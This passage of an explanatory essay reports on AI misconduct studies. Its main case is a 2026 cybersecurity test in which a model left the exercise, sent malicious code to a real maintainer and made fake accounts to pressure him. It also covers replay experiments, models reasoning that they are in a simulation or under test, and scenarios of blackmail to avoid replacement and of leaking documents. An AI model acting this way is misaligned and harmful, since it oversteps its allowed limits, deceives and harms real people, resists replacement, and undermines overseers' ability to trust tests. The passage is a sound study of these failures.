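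Researchers can also return a model to the same point in a story hundreds of times, changing one sentence each time, which they can't do with people.

### A target who was real

AISI did this after one of its own tests went wrong. In July 2026 it gave models a cybersecurity exercise that required them to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and that the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 left the exercise and submitted malicious code to a real software project. It then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. The attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence of harm to anyone.

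The model had referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In August AISI could not yet say how far the model had believed this, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tried to find out in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They edited the model's summary of its own progress and let it continue from there with a simulated internet. The edits added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise.

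After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly when the researchers asked whether an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But the clarifications didn't lower the attack rate. Even with all 16 clarifications, the model continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Disbelief therefore doesn't seem to explain the attacks. In the trolley experiments, people who doubted the stated outcome were less willing to act on it, so their choices followed their beliefs. Mythos 5, by contrast, could say that the maintainer was real and still attack. An order not to attack had a large effect, but the researchers detected no effect from the facts that made the attack wrong.

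Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated, more often than the other models tested. It treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial, although the year really was 2026. It argued that the maintainer couldn't be a stranger because a responsible exercise would never involve attacking one, which assumes the attack was part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of bad reason, all of which supported the conclusion that would let the model carry on.

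A critic could call the replays contrived too, because the maintainer in them was simulated and a model that doubted the clarifications would have been right. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay results because it so often suspected a simulation. In 89 percent of runs on a separate set of 100 invented scenarios, Astra stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. Mythos 5 did so in less than 10 percent of runs. Its original attack also took place on the real internet.

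In those 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, Astra in 32 percent, Opus 5 in 1 percent and Opus 5.5 in none. These figures could be too high or too low, because a model that thinks its targets are fake may attack more freely than it would in real use, while one that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better. Anthropic's newer models attacked less than Mythos 5 but also suspected more often that their conduct was being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether training or this suspicion explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute it to training.

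They recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when a model writes that it is in a simulation. Models sometimes write this during real work, and OpenAI found such statements in 0.76 percent of its internal traffic. Someone answering a questionnaire about trolleys can reasonably say "I knew it was only a story", because the answer can't hurt anyone. That excuse is a poor one for a model that can't reliably distinguish a simulation from a real computer network.

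In its own assessment, published on the same day as AISI's, Anthropic counted unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the fake accounts "a severe form of dishonesty". In September, after reviewing several similar incidents in its own tests, Anthropic described two recurring faults: biased reasoning, in which Claude disregarded or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and recklessness in pursuit of a task. Anthropic and AISI largely agree about what went wrong, but because they shared transcripts and discussed their findings, their agreement is weaker confirmation than two separate investigations would give.

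We can't estimate from the nine runs how often Mythos 5 would do this for an ordinary customer. Bot Mutiny also quotes AISI's admission that its design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behavior. But the maintainer was a real person, so it is no longer plausible that models misbehave only toward invented people. Hugging Face was not part of any experimenter's scenario either when OpenAI's agents (about 700, according to METR's August report) attacked it that same month.

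### What the models were after

Contrivance weakens claims about motive the most. Anthropic wrote that models in the blackmail study had "intentionally" chosen harm, but the models could have acted the same way to protect an assigned goal, to resist replacement, or to play the part the story seemed to call for.

In another of Anthropic's scenarios, the company's direction still conflicted with the model's goal, but the emails guaranteed that nobody would replace or restrict the model. It could leak confidential documents to a rival that shared its goal, though doing so would not increase the model's own influence. All 16 models leaked the documents, at rates from 4 to 100 percent. Self-preservation therefore isn't necessary for this kind of misconduct, but the models could still have been role-playing.

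Role-play is a less satisfying explanation for the attack on the maintainer, because the exercise had no villain and no threat of replacement. Järviniemi and colleagues think training may have favored reasoning that lets a model finish its task, whatever the evidence. They call their support for this relatively indirect, since they don't know the details of how Anthropic trained Mythos 5. Even if they are right, the fact that Mythos 5 broke rules to finish a cybersecurity exercise does little to explain why Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an executive who was about to replace it.
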